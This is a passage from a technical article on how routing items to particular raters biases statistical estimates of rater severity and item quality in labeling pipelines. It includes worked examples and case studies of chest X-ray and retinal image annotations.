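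*Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) gives the exact condition, which Zermelo and Ford had worked out decades earlier. For pass-or-fail labels, each line in the drawing becomes an arrow, from the item to the rater for a pass and from the rater to the item for a fail. The best-fitting values are finite and unique if you can follow the arrows from any point to any other.

More labels of the same kind will eventually resolve a Guttman split, because every reversal has some chance of happening under the model, but they will never resolve disconnection. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that no amount of data can rank two items from groups that nobody has compared.

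### What survives and what is arbitrary

Linacre also wrote Facets, a program for fitting the MFRM. The Winsteps help page *Subset connectedness* explains how to read Facets output when the data split into disconnected subsets. Comparisons within a subset are still valid, as are comparisons between criteria that all the raters use. In the page's example, student 1 is 2.34 logits more able than student 2, who is in the same subset. Student 1 also appears to be 0.54 logits more able than student 11, who is in another subset, but that figure is arbitrary because the program has printed one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well.

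Disconnection does not affect the standard errors or the fit statistics. An analyst could therefore see small standard errors and good fit and still have no basis for comparing the specialists with the generalists.

Winsteps' *Subsets.txt* gives a small example. Two senior scientists rate the creativity of Anne, Betty and Chris, and two others rate David, Edward, Fred and George. All four scientists use the same five criteria and a scale that goes up to 9. The first pair's ratings average 4.97 and the second pair's 4.53. The two obvious ways to connect these sets of ratings both require an assumption.

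The first option is to anchor the raters, which means assuming that the two pairs of judges are equally severe on average. The 0.44-point gap then reflects a difference in creativity between the two groups of junior scientists they rated. The second is to group-anchor the items, which here means assuming that the two groups are equally creative on average. Individuals can still differ within each group, but the gap then reflects a difference in severity between the pairs of judges.

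The choice can change the ranking. Chris averages 4.1 and David 4.0, so Chris is slightly ahead if the judges are equally severe. If the two groups are equally creative, David's average goes up by 0.44 and he is ahead by about 0.34. Betty comes first either way, with an average of 6.3. The highest average in the second group is George's, at 5.3 before the adjustment and about 5.7 after it.

### Why routing breaks the usual assumption

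Group-anchoring the items is reasonable if they were assigned to raters at random, though Linacre warns that small groups may still differ by chance. A difficulty router makes the groups different on purpose. If it sends answers to hard prompts to B, and the chatbot does worse on hard prompts, then it is wrong to assume that the two sets of answers are equally good. In the table at the start of this section, that assumption would force the second explanation. If the first explanation is true, B will look 1.5 logits too severe and the answers to hard prompts will score 1.5 logits too high.

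A router that selects answers that are hard to label, rather than answers of low quality, has a less predictable effect. It might send B the answers close to the pass mark. Their average location would match that of the remaining answers only if the remaining answers also averaged out at the pass mark. The equivalent assumption in GLAD is that both panels receive equally easy items, which is false here because the router sends B the harder ones.

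The assumption can also enter without anyone choosing it. Many Bayesian models treat all items as draws from one population and all raters as draws from another. Suppose item locations have a standard deviation of 1 logit and rater severities one of 0.5, and two raters each label a separate batch of 100 items. The average locations of two random batches would usually differ much less than the severities of two raters, so with enough labels per item, the model would attribute about 96% of the gap between the batches to the raters (0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01)). It would give this single answer without warning, even though a router had chosen the batches.

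Anchoring the raters avoids this error but assumes that the two panels are equally severe on average. Even the trained examiners in the German exam differed widely in severity. Averages over large panels vary less, as long as both panels come from the same pool. Senior reviewers usually come from a different pool than other reviewers, and a company may have promoted them partly for being strict.

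Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* considers a similar case, in which weaker candidates choose to write about a day at the zoo and stronger ones choose Einstein's theory of relativity. It concludes that the analyst needs information from outside the data. One source is virtual equating, in which the analyst picks consistently rated essays on each topic, spaced about half a logit apart, and experts line up the two sets so that essays showing the same ability are level. A labeling team could have experts do the same with answers to easy and hard prompts. The result would depend on the experts' judgment, but that is probably better than relying on an assumption known to be false.

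### Reporting a range

When no such information exists, the analyst should report how the conclusion changes with the anchor. Winsteps advises trying both standard anchors, and the analyst can easily try values between and beyond them too.

Suppose generalists pass 80% of the answers to easy prompts (log-odds of 1.39) and specialists pass 50% of the answers to hard ones (log-odds of 0). Assume for simplicity that all the answers in a group are equally good. The company wants to know what share of the hard-prompt answers the generalists would have passed. If the specialists are more severe than the generalists by s logits, the generalists' log-odds of passing a hard-prompt answer would be s.

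| Extra severity of the specialists (logits) | How much better the easy-prompt answers are (logits) | Hard-prompt answers the generalists would pass |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.89 | 38% |
| 0 (equal raters) | 1.39 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 73% |
| 1.39 (equal items) | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 88% |

The chatbot does worse on hard prompts unless the specialists are at least 1.39 logits stricter than the generalists. The claim that at least 60% of its hard-prompt answers would satisfy the generalists is more fragile, because it holds only if the specialists are at least 0.41 logits stricter.

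A little outside knowledge can narrow the range. If an independent test has shown that the chatbot does no better on hard prompts than on easy ones, the company can rule out the last row. If it is confident that its specialists are no more lenient than its generalists, it can also rule out the first. The answer is then between 50% and 80%. This range isn't a confidence interval, and more labels from the same pipeline would not narrow it. Reporting the range is still more honest than reporting either 50% or 80% alone, and it will be enough for some decisions.

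### Weak connections

A single shared item can connect two panels, and the software will then stop warning about subsets. The estimates may still be nearly useless. Jochmans and Weidner (2019), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, worked out how precision depends on the network. Their model is linear, so in a labeling project each rating would be the item's location minus the rater's severity plus a random error with variance σ². For a rater in connected data, they proved that

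σ²/d − 2σ²/m ≤ variance of the estimated severity ≤ (σ²/d) × (1 + 1/(λ₂h)) − 2σ²/m

Here d is the number of labels the rater gave, m is the number of labels in the whole dataset, and h is the harmonic mean of the number of labels each of the rater's items received. If λ₂h is large, the variance is close to σ²/d and depends mainly on how much the rater has labeled. If λ₂h is small, the upper limit on the variance is far higher.

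The remaining term, λ₂, is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the network. It measures how hard it is to cut the network in two. λ₂ is large if a random walk from rater to item to rater could soon be anywhere in the network, and close to zero if the walk stays among the specialists for a long time before reaching the generalists. For any cut, λ₂ is at most twice the share of the smaller side's line-ends that belong to lines crossing the cut.

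In one example, two panels have ten raters each, and each panel labels its own 100 items. Every item gets two labels, so each rater gives 20. Some raters then label extra items from the other panel's set, and these extra labels are called bridges. In the 2016 version of their paper, Jochmans and Weidner showed that if everyone's position within their own group were already known, the estimated gap between the groups would have a variance of σ² divided by the number of bridges. In practice those positions are also estimated, so the true error is larger.

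| Bridging labels | λ₂ is at most | Standard error of the gap between panels is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | σ |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.2σ |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1σ |

With one bridge, the upper limit on a rater's variance is more than 5σ², about 100 times the σ²/20 you would expect from the rater's 20 labels. Extra labels inside the panels can't bring the standard error of the gap below σ. Jochmans and Weidner's result has an electrical analogy. If every label were a wire with the same resistance, the variance of the difference between two raters would be proportional to the resistance between them. All the current between the panels has to pass through the bridge, so adding wires inside either panel can't bring the total resistance below that of the bridge.

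Jochmans and Weidner also examined two real networks. One linked 11,945 North Carolina elementary-school teachers who had taught some of the same pupils. Its λ₂ was only 0.0039, partly because few teachers change schools. The variance of the teachers' estimated effects was on average 2.5 times the value given by the simple formula σ²/d, so standard errors based on the formula were about 40% too small. The other network linked 365 occupations through people who had changed jobs. Its λ₂ was 0.3289, and the formula was only about 3% off. Comparisons between teachers within one school are easier, and comparisons within one pool of raters should be too.

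These results concern only random error. They take the network as given and assume that errors average zero regardless of who labels which item. Routing can still bias the estimates, even in well-connected data.

### Biases that change with the kind of item

The usual way to connect two panels is to have them label some of the same items, and easy items cost the least to label. Sharing only easy items is enough only if each rater's severity is the same for every kind of item. Sachdeva and colleagues found that severity varied with the kind of item in hate-speech ratings, a pattern called a rater-by-type interaction.

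Suppose A and B share a set of easy-prompt answers, and B is 0.3 logits more severe than A on them. Only B labels the hard-prompt answers, and B passes 40% of them. A model with one severity per rater would estimate that A would have passed 47%. But B may know the hard subjects well and notice mistakes that A would miss. If B is 1.3 logits more severe than A on hard-prompt answers, A would have passed 71%. Both figures fit the labels equally well, because adding the same constant to B's bias on hard-prompt answers and to the locations of all those answers leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Sharing another thousand easy-prompt answers would only make the 0.3 estimate more precise.

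This is visible in the drawing of points and lines if B is split into two points, "B on easy" and "B on hard". The shared labels all attach to the first point and the hard-prompt answers to the second, so the network is in two pieces again.

If A also rated some hard-prompt answers, the analyst could estimate how much more severe B is than A on those answers, but not whether both are too severe. When A is also split into two points, one for each kind of answer, the easy and hard halves of the drawing remain separate. The analyst has to join them with an assumption, typically that the panel's average severity is the same on both kinds.

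Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. In an example from *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026), a judge compares items 1, 2 and 3 with one another and items 4, 5 and 6 with one another, but never compares across the two sets. The judge might value the whole first set more highly, but none of their comparisons would show it. Other judges' comparisons can link the sets, but using them requires an assumption about how much this judge's preferences differ from the other judges'.

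More flexible models still need such assumptions. The model of Mignemi and colleagues, for instance, treats changes in a rater's severity between items as scatter around the rater's average. If a specialist is harsher on all hard items but labels only those, the extra harshness cannot be estimated from the specialist's own labels, because they include no easier items for comparison.

Zhang and Esposito treat a reviewer's severity as specific to each way the interviewing agent can fail, such as freezing or interrupting the candidate. They point out that subtracting one leniency constant per reviewer would leave errors in the scores for individual failures. A firm that repairs whatever scores worst might then repair the wrong problem.

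Exam boards face a version of this problem when two groups of candidates take different tests plus a short common test. The common test shows how the groups compare on its own questions, but no one observes how either group would have done on the other's test. San Martín and González (2022), in *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design*, argue that the standard methods fill this gap with assumptions, and that the field had not recognized it as an identification problem, meaning one that more data of the same kind can't solve. They use partial identification, which means reporting every answer that the data and any credible assumptions allow. For a pipeline in which only specialists see hard items, that means reporting a table like the one above, with the specialists' extra severity on hard items in the first column.

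## Bias when difficulty decides who labels

When the data are connected, a fitting program returns one answer instead of infinitely many, but that answer can still be wrong. Each rater sees only some of the items, and most programs assume the other labels are missing by chance. With a difficulty router, which labels are missing depends on how difficult each item is.

### When an analyst can ignore the routing

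In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely leave the cause of missing data out of a model. Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, apply his two conditions to exams in which students answer different questions. For labeling, the conditions are:

- **Missing at random.** Given the data in the analysis, the chance that a rater receives an item does not depend on anything unobserved, such as the item's true location or the labels that other raters would have given it.
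- **Distinctness.** Knowing the routing rule would not rule out any values of the severities or locations. A manager who sends hard items to the strictest raters breaks this condition, because the assignments then contain information about severity.

If both conditions hold, the assignment is ignorable, and maximum likelihood gives the same estimates with or without a model of the routing. Whether they hold depends on the analysis as well as the router. If a router uses only a predicted difficulty score, the labels are missing at random in an analysis that includes the score, but usually not in one that omits it.

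Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, give a similar pair of conditions for exams in which students choose their questions. Applied to labeling, the first condition is that, given the labels already collected, the choice of rater does not depend on the missing labels. A crowd worker who skips images she expects to get wrong violates it. The second is that, given the same collected labels, the choice does not depend on the items' locations or the raters' severities. A router that sends poor answers to senior reviewers violates the second condition. According to Bradlow and Thomas, the standard methods need both conditions except in extraordinary circumstances, and the common IRT models do not remove the problem.

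### One distribution for all items

Random-effects models treat all items as draws from one population. Fitting them usually means assuming that the population follows a single bell curve and averaging the likelihood over each item's possible locations on it, which gives the marginal likelihood.

Suppose each rating equals the item's location minus the rater's severity, plus noise. Locations and noise each have a variance of 1, and severities have a variance of 0.25. A rater of average severity receives 100 items that nobody else labels, and the mean location of these items is 1 below average. The ratings therefore average about −1.

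Under the model, the average of 100 random items with their noise has a variance of (1 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.02. Splitting the shortfall in proportion to the two variances, as before, gives an estimated severity of

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.02) ≈ 0.93

The true severity is 0. Adding 0.93 to the ratings raises the batch average from −1 to −0.07, so the correction removes nearly all of a real difference. The error grows with more items, while the reported standard error shrinks.

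| Items labeled | Estimated severity (true value 0) | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

More labels per item reduce the error. Suppose a second rater, whose severity is known to be average, also labels the 100 items. That rater's labels also average −1, but the model attributes half of any low rating to noise, so it puts the items' average at only −0.5. It attributes the rest to the first rater and estimates a severity of 0.47. With five labels per item the estimate falls to 0.19, and with ten it falls to 0.10. The estimates are wrong in all three cases even though the data are connected.

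Lockwood and McCaffrey (2007), in *Controlling for individual heterogeneity in longitudinal models, with applications to student achievement*, call this shrinkage "bias compression". They studied how to estimate teachers' effects from pupils' test scores when pupils are not assigned to teachers at random. Pupils correspond to items, teachers to raters, and scores per pupil to labels per item. In their formula, the bias is proportional to

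1 − ρT ÷ (1 + ρ(T − 1))

where T is the number of scores per pupil and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between pupils. With five scores and a ρ of 0.7 to 0.8, which is typical of school tests, this factor is only 0.05 to 0.08. Lockwood and McCaffrey conclude that random effects can be good enough in such data. A labeling project with two labels per item and a ρ of 0.5 has a factor of 0.33, so it has much less protection.

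### Separate distributions and Mundlak's correction

One remedy is to give each type of item its own bell curve. Eggen and Verhelst tested this on simulated exams with 1,000 weak students and 1,000 strong ones. Each group answered six questions, three of them shared. The Rasch model treats students and questions symmetrically, so the results also apply to labeling if students stand for items and questions for raters. A difficult question then corresponds to a severe rater. The last column uses conditional likelihood, which the next subsection explains.

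| Rater | Items rated | True severity | One distribution | Two distributions | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | −2.0 | −1.52 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| 2 | Poor | −1.0 | −0.42 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| 3 | Poor | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | Good | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 8 | Good | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 | Good | 2.0 | 1.48 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

Raters 4 to 6 labeled both kinds of item, and all the methods estimated their severities well. Fitting one distribution to all the items made raters who saw only poor items look about half a logit too severe, and those who saw only good items about half a logit too lenient. Raters 3 and 7 appeared equally severe, although they were a full logit apart. (The paper prints the conditional estimate for rater 3 without its minus sign.) These errors occurred even though each item had six labels and three raters labeled both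 kinds. Eggen and Verhelst warn that analysts often make the mistake of using one distribution, even though standard programs allow for several groups.

An analyst who doesn't know the router's score can treat the panel that received each item as the item's type. This is harder on a crowdsourcing platform, where almost every item has a different set of raters. The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a more flexible correction in 1978, now called correlated random effects. Applied to labeling, it lets an item's expected location depend on who labeled it, such as the share of its labels that came from specialists.

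Suppose routine items get two labels from generalists, and hard items get one from a generalist and one from a specialist. The generalists' labels average 0 on routine items and −1 on hard ones. Specialists gave half the labels on hard items, so the model estimates that an item's expected location falls by 2 as the specialist share goes from 0 to 1. It therefore predicts an average of −1 on hard items. The specialists' labels also average −1, so the model correctly estimates their severity as 0. Random effects without the correction would have given a severity of about 0.5.

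If each item had only one label, the specialist share would be 1 for every specialist label and 0 for every other label, so the model could not separate the two effects. Mundlak's correction therefore needs some items labeled by both specialists and other raters. For pass-or-fail labels, the correction also depends on correctly specifying the relation between rater mix and location.

### Conditional likelihood

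A third remedy, which gave the 1.10-logit gap between the two examiners earlier, makes no assumption about how item locations are distributed. Suppose raters A and B, with severities a and b, both give a pass or a fail to an item at location x. In the Rasch model,

P(A passes, B fails) = e^(x−a) ÷ [(1 + e^(x−a)) × (1 + e^(x−b))]

P(A fails, B passes) = e^(x−b) ÷ [(1 + e^(x−a)) × (1 + e^(x−b))]

The denominators are the same, so dividing the first line by the second leaves e^(b−a). If the two raters differ on an item, the chance that A is the one who passed it is therefore

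e^(b−a) ÷ (1 + e^(b−a))

The location x cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the router shared only the hardest items or mostly easy ones with a few hard ones. Suppose A and B differ on 60 shared items, of which A passed 40 and B passed 20. The likelihood is highest when the formula gives 40 ÷ 60, which requires e^(b−a) = 2. B is therefore more severe by ln 2, or 0.69 logits, with a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/20) = 0.27.

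With more than two raters, the method compares label patterns that have the same number of passes. It removed the bias in Eggen and Verhelst's simulation without using the item types in the model of locations, as the last column of the table shows.

Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2022), in *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling*, recommend conditional likelihood for a wide range of problems in which hidden traits are related to the observed variables. They contrast it with joint estimation, which estimates a location for every item alongside the severities. Joint estimation also avoids assuming a distribution, but it estimates each location from very few labels. With two raters per item, the estimated gap approaches exactly twice the true gap as the number of items grows. In the example above, it would be 1.39 logits instead of 0.69. With n raters per item, multiplying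 the estimate by (n − 1) ÷ n approximately corrects it.

Conditional likelihood can't use items that only one rater labeled, or shared items on which all raters agreed. It requires the Rasch form, because the item locations no longer cancel if the model must estimate how consistent each rater is. It also doesn't remove a rater-by-type interaction. If B is harsher than A only on hard items, the estimated gap between them will depend on how many hard items they shared.

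It also estimates only the severities, so the analyst still has to score the items. Scoring them with a single bell curve brings back some of the bias. In the earlier example with variances of 1, hard items with a true mean of −1 and two labels each would get scores averaging −0.67, even if every severity were exact.

### Routing on earlier labels

Sometimes the router assigns items using labels that are part of the data. For example, B might recheck only the items that A failed. There would then be no items that A passed and B failed, and the conditional estimate would make B infinitely more lenient than A, even if they were equally severe.

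Eggen and Verhelst simulated a milder version with 4,000 students. In labeling terms, three raters label every item. Items with at most one pass then go to one panel of four raters, and the rest go to another panel of four. Two raters serve on both panels. For the two raters who saw only the low-scoring items, the conditional likelihood estimates of severity were −1.71 and −1.42, while the true values were −1.25 and −1.00. For the two who saw only the high-scoring items, the estimates were 1.39 and 1.67, while the true values were 1.00 and 1.25.

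The errors arise because some items get low scores from the first three raters by chance. The next panel tends to score these items higher, which makes the panel look lenient. The reverse happens with items that first get high scores by chance.

Marginal likelihood with one distribution is valid here because routing depends only on the first three labels, which the analysis includes. Using a separate distribution for each group would be a mistake, because the model requires the labels to be independent judgments of the item. The router sorted the items by their first labels, so those labels are no longer independent within each group.

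An analyst can also repair the conditional method. When Eggen and Verhelst left the first three raters out of the estimation, the four biased severity estimates became −1.33, −1.02, 0.99 and 1.29, close to the true values. Zwitser and Maris instead change the likelihood so that it compares only patterns of labels that the routing rule allows (*Conditional Statistical Inference with Multistage Testing Designs*, 2015). *Estimating Item Parameters in Multistage Designs With the tmt Package in R* describes software for this correction.

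| What decides the routing | Marginal, one distribution | Marginal, one distribution per group | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Item type or difficulty score | Biased | Valid | Valid |
| Earlier labels kept in the data | Valid | Biased | Biased unless corrected |

The table assumes connected data and raters who fit the Rasch model. Many pipelines combine two kinds of routing. For instance, they assign items to panels by topic and then send low-scoring ones to a senior reviewer. A marginal model can handle this combination if it has a separate distribution for each topic but does not have a separate one for the items sent to the senior reviewer.

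### When people choose

*A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes an experiment by Wang, Wainer and Thissen in which 225 students said which question in each pair they would rather answer, then had to answer both. In one pair, only 20% preferred the much harder question. Those students did far better on the easier question, so they had chosen badly. The students who preferred the easier question did better on both questions than those who preferred the harder one.

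If the students had answered only the questions they chose, mainly weaker students would have answered the hard question, and it would have looked even harder than it was. The experimenters could see this only because every student answered every question.

Pena and colleagues also describe simulations by Bradlow and Thomas, who broke each of their conditions in turn. The simulations used 5,000 examinees and 200 questions. Fifty questions were compulsory, and the rest formed 75 pairs to choose from. When examinees could tell which questions they would get right, every kind of question looked too easy, especially those in the pairs. When the choice depended on ability, hard questions looked too hard and easy ones too easy. Crowdsourcing workers who skip the items they would get wrong will likewise make the items look easier to label than they are.

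A model can account for which questions people choose, but one such model needs separate parameters for every combination a person could pick. Pena and colleagues calculate that choosing 20 questions from 50 would require about 94 trillion parameters. Their own model estimates difficulty partly from which questions people tend to choose together. It did substantially better than the standard Rasch model in their simulations, but it depends on choice patterns that reflect difficulty.

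These studies have no human raters. *Item Response Theory Modeling for Examinee-selected Items with Rater Effect* (Liu, Qiu and Wang, 2019) simulated exams in which examinees chose which items to answer and raters differed in severity. Conventional models that ignored either the choice of items or the differences in severity gave biased estimates. A new model that accounted for both worked well, as did conditional likelihood and pairwise estimation when the Rasch model fitted the data.

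The bias can also affect how skilled a rater appears. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, simulated 5,000 examinees who each answered one compulsory essay question and chose between an easier and a harder one. Two raters marked each question. Rater 4, who marked the harder question, had the best true discrimination of the six raters, at 4.2.

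| How examinees chose | Share answering the harder question | Rater 4's estimated discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, everyone answered everything | 100% | 4.02 |
| At random | 50% | 3.84 |
| By test-taking skill unrelated to proficiency | 25% | 3.53 |
| By proficiency, with stronger examinees choosing the easier question | 25% | 2.51 |

In the last row, Rater 4 dropped from first to third among the six raters. Some of the decline comes from Rater 4 having fewer essays to mark. But the last two rows have the same share of essays, so the fall from 3.53 to 2.51 between them comes from which examinees chose the question. The four raters who marked the other questions were mostly unaffected.

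### Escalation on disagreement

Suppose a pipeline sends an item to a third reader only when readers A and B disagree. A and B each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly, and their errors are independent.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% |
| Only A right | 0.9 × 0.1 | 9% |
| Only B right | 0.1 × 0.9 | 9% |
| Both wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |

The two readers disagree on 18% of the items, and on those each is right half the time. A manager who scored them only on disputed items would conclude that they were guessing. Two readers with 99% accuracy would also score 50%, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Disputed items do show which reader is better. If reader A were 95% accurate and reader B 85%, A would be right on 77% of the disputed items.

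So far all the items have been equally hard, so readers have disagreed only by chance. Now suppose each reader is right on 98% of easy items and 82% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy is still 90%. The readers disagree on about 4% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, so hard items make up 88% of those sent to the third reader. A third reader as good as the first two would be right on only 84% of the items sent to them. The share of items that both first readers get wrong rises from 1% to 1.6%. Almost all of these are hard items, and none reach the third reader.

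Severity is also difficult to estimate from disputed items. If a third reader, C, labels only the 60 items on which A and B differed, and C's severity is exactly halfway between theirs (0.35 logits from each), then C passes half of the items that A passed and half of those that B passed.

| First labels | C passes | C fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passed, B failed | 20 | 20 |
| A failed, B passed | 10 | 10 |

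Among the items on which A and C disagree, A passed 20 and C passed 10, so C appears more severe than A by ln 2, which would put C at B's severity. Among the items on which B and C disagree, C passed 20 and B passed 10, so C appears more lenient than B by ln 2, which would put C at A's severity. Both comparisons are wrong, and they contradict each other.

Zwitser and Maris's correction removes the contradiction but cannot estimate C's severity. A and B give each disputed item exactly one pass between them, so the item's total number of passes determines C's label. The correction conditions the likelihood on that total, which cancels out C's severity.

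Marginal likelihood can still estimate it if the analyst has A's and B's labels on all the items, including those they agreed on. Those labels show how item locations are distributed, and so roughly where the disputed items lie. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of that distribution, unless C also labels a random sample of all the items. If the project kept only its final labels, the analyst can't make this estimate, because the data don't show why C received those 60 items.

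## Evidence from medical imaging

VinDr-CXR is a public collection of 18,000 chest X-rays from two large hospitals in Vietnam, used to train and test software that looks for signs of disease. In *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) report that 17 radiologists with at least eight years of experience labeled the scans, and that each of the 15,000 training scans went to three of them. The radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities such as nodules or an enlarged aorta and gave an overall verdict, which could be "No finding". They didn't know the patient's history or one another's answers, and the organizers shuffled the images before assigning them.

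*Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same three radiologists, R8, R9 and R10, read 3,315 of the 3,516 abnormal training scans (94.28%). If the organizers had assigned scans at random and in equal numbers, any particular trio would have read about one scan in 680. The paper gives no reason for the pattern, although two members of the research team had helped build the dataset.

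Nguyen and colleagues count 4,394 abnormal training scans, while Le and colleagues count 3,516. Le and colleagues don't explain the difference, but 80% of 4,394 is 3,515.2, so they had probably set aside a fifth of the scans for validation. If they chose that fifth at random, the 94% should hold for the whole training set. Similarly, Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023), in *Prevention is better than cure*, found that the trio made 95% of all findings in the version of the data used for a public competition.

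There are two obvious explanations. Somebody may have routed the abnormal scans to the three radiologists. Or these three may mark things that the other 14 ignore, so that a scan was labeled abnormal because they had read it.

### Different scans or different readers

Hryniewska and colleagues sorted the 17 radiologists into three groups. A radiologist on their team re-read ten "No finding" scans from each of the 17. The last column adds up the results.

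| Readers | Share of findings | Agreed with both colleagues on all findings | Patient data in the files | "No finding" scans with a missed abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R7 | Almost none (3 findings, all by R2) | 100% | Age mostly missing, sex missing or "other" | 9 of 70 |
| R8–R10 | 95% | 46% | Not described | 5 of 30 |
| R11–R17 | About 5% | 94% | Sex mostly recorded | 18 of 70 |

The patient data are the best evidence that the radiologists read different mixes of scans. A radiologist's strictness can't change whether a file records the patient's sex, so if that rate differs between radiologists, the organizers can't have assigned all 15,000 scans at random. They may have shuffled the scans only within separate batches, which would still have kept the radiologists blind to one another's work.

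The re-reading also suggests that the batches differed. Each member of the trio read more than 6,000 scans. If they shared about 6,500, then roughly 64% of their scans were labeled abnormal, compared with 3% of the other 8,500. If all the readers had received similar scans, the trio would have marked something in most of the scans that R1–R7 cleared, but the outside radiologist found something in only 13% of those. By that radiologist's standard, the trio's scans could be equally healthy only if almost nine in ten of the scans they called abnormal were normal. This is possible, since nobody on Hryniewska's team re-read those scans, but unlikely. A blind re-reading of 100 of them would settle whether the trio's scans were equally healthy.

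So the trio almost certainly received more abnormal scans. The other readers may also have marked too little. R1–R7 reported three findings in total, although about one in eight of their re-read scans had one. Seven experienced radiologists are unlikely to have missed nearly everything, so the organizers may have selected scans after the readers labeled them. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022) describes a larger pool of 54,485 scans that 17 radiologists labeled for the same project. If the organizers filled out the public set with scans that three readers had already found normal, R1–R7 would have almost no findings because any scan with a finding would have been excluded. However, Nguyen and colleagues mention no such step and write that they picked the 18,000 scans at random from the filtered images.

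Anyone with the released file can check some of this, because it lists the reader behind every training label. The first thing to count is the scans that only one reader marked. Nguyen and colleagues' table counts labels by majority vote, so its abnormal scans should be those on which at least two readers found something. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 4,394 scans as those on which at least one reader did. Both descriptions can be right only if no scan was marked by only one reader. That would be strange for independent readers, especially the trio, who often disagreed about what a scan showed.

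A second check is to count the scans that the trio shared with other readers. There may be few or none, because Hryniewska and colleagues report that the three worked on the same part of the data, and each scan had only three readers. If there are none, the data are disconnected, and no model can estimate from the labels alone how strict the trio is compared with the other 14 readers.

The agreement rates in the table can be misleading because some readers had scans that were easier to agree on. R1–R7 agreed with their colleagues every time, on scans that nearly everyone calls normal. R8–R10 had to agree on which of 14 overlapping categories applied to sick patients, and they did so less than half the time. One of the categories, lung opacity, covers six of the others. A pipeline that weighted readers by agreement would give R1–R7 the most weight, even though their task was easier.

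Software trained on these labels can learn to recognize the batches as well as the diseases. If scans from one source are nearly always labeled normal, any trace of the source in the image helps predict the label. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that this kind of bias is hard to remove during or after training.

### Two senior readers and a different set of findings

Three radiologists independently labeled each of the 3,000 test scans. In an extra stage, two radiologists with more experience reviewed those labels and discussed the disagreements until they agreed on a final label. The share of abnormal scans is nearly the same in the training and test sets, but the shares of individual findings differ.

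| Finding | Training set, majority of three readers | Test set, decided by two senior readers |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 29.3% | 31.6% |
| Enlarged aorta | 15.65% | 7.33% |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 6.78% | 7.23% |
| Calcification | 1.18% | 6.47% |
| Interstitial lung disease | 1.01% | 7.37% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.41% | 2.87% |

At the training rate, about 12 of the 3,000 test scans would show atelectasis, but 86 have that final label. Patients in the training and test sets may differ somewhat. Where the files record an age, the median is 44 in the training set and 32 in the test set, although only a quarter of training scans have a plausible age. Younger patients would have fewer enlarged aortas, but they would not have five times as much calcification.

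The labeling procedure probably accounts for much of the difference. A majority vote drops any finding that only one reader spots, while the senior readers could keep it. They could also apply their own conventions. The radiologist on Hryniewska's team noticed that some readers mark an enlarged aorta in an old patient as abnormal and others accept it as normal for the age. Two senior readers who accepted it as normal would remove many such labels. To separate these effects, an analyst would need the first three readers' labels, but the public test set has only the final labels and no reader names.

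Le and colleagues trained the same detection software separately on R8's, R9's and R10's labels. It scored 0.121, 0.132 and 0.124 respectively on the test set, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three annotators had labeled the same scans, so routing can't explain these small differences. But R9's slight lead could mean that R9 is more accurate or judges more like the two senior readers.

### Adjudication in diabetic retinopathy

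Doctors grade photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared ways of combining grades on 1,958 photographs from 998 people. Three retina specialists graded every photograph alone, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until all three agreed. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the whole set. Because all six doctors graded the same photographs (a crossed design), no one's results depend on having received harder ones.

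The specialists often changed their grades during discussion. Of the photographs that the panel finally judged to show at least moderate disease, each specialist had initially identified between 74.4% and 82.1%, with few false alarms. A majority vote of their initial grades identified 88.1%, missing nearly one case in eight. Discussion raised grades more often than it lowered them, but rarely changed one by more than one step.

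Part of this improvement comes from finding real lesions. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), and in 20% the disagreement came from an artifact, such as dust on the lens that looked like a lesion. A second look can correct such mistakes regardless of who takes it. However, the reviewer shared the panel's specialty and might have noticed the ophthalmologists' errors more readily than the panel's.

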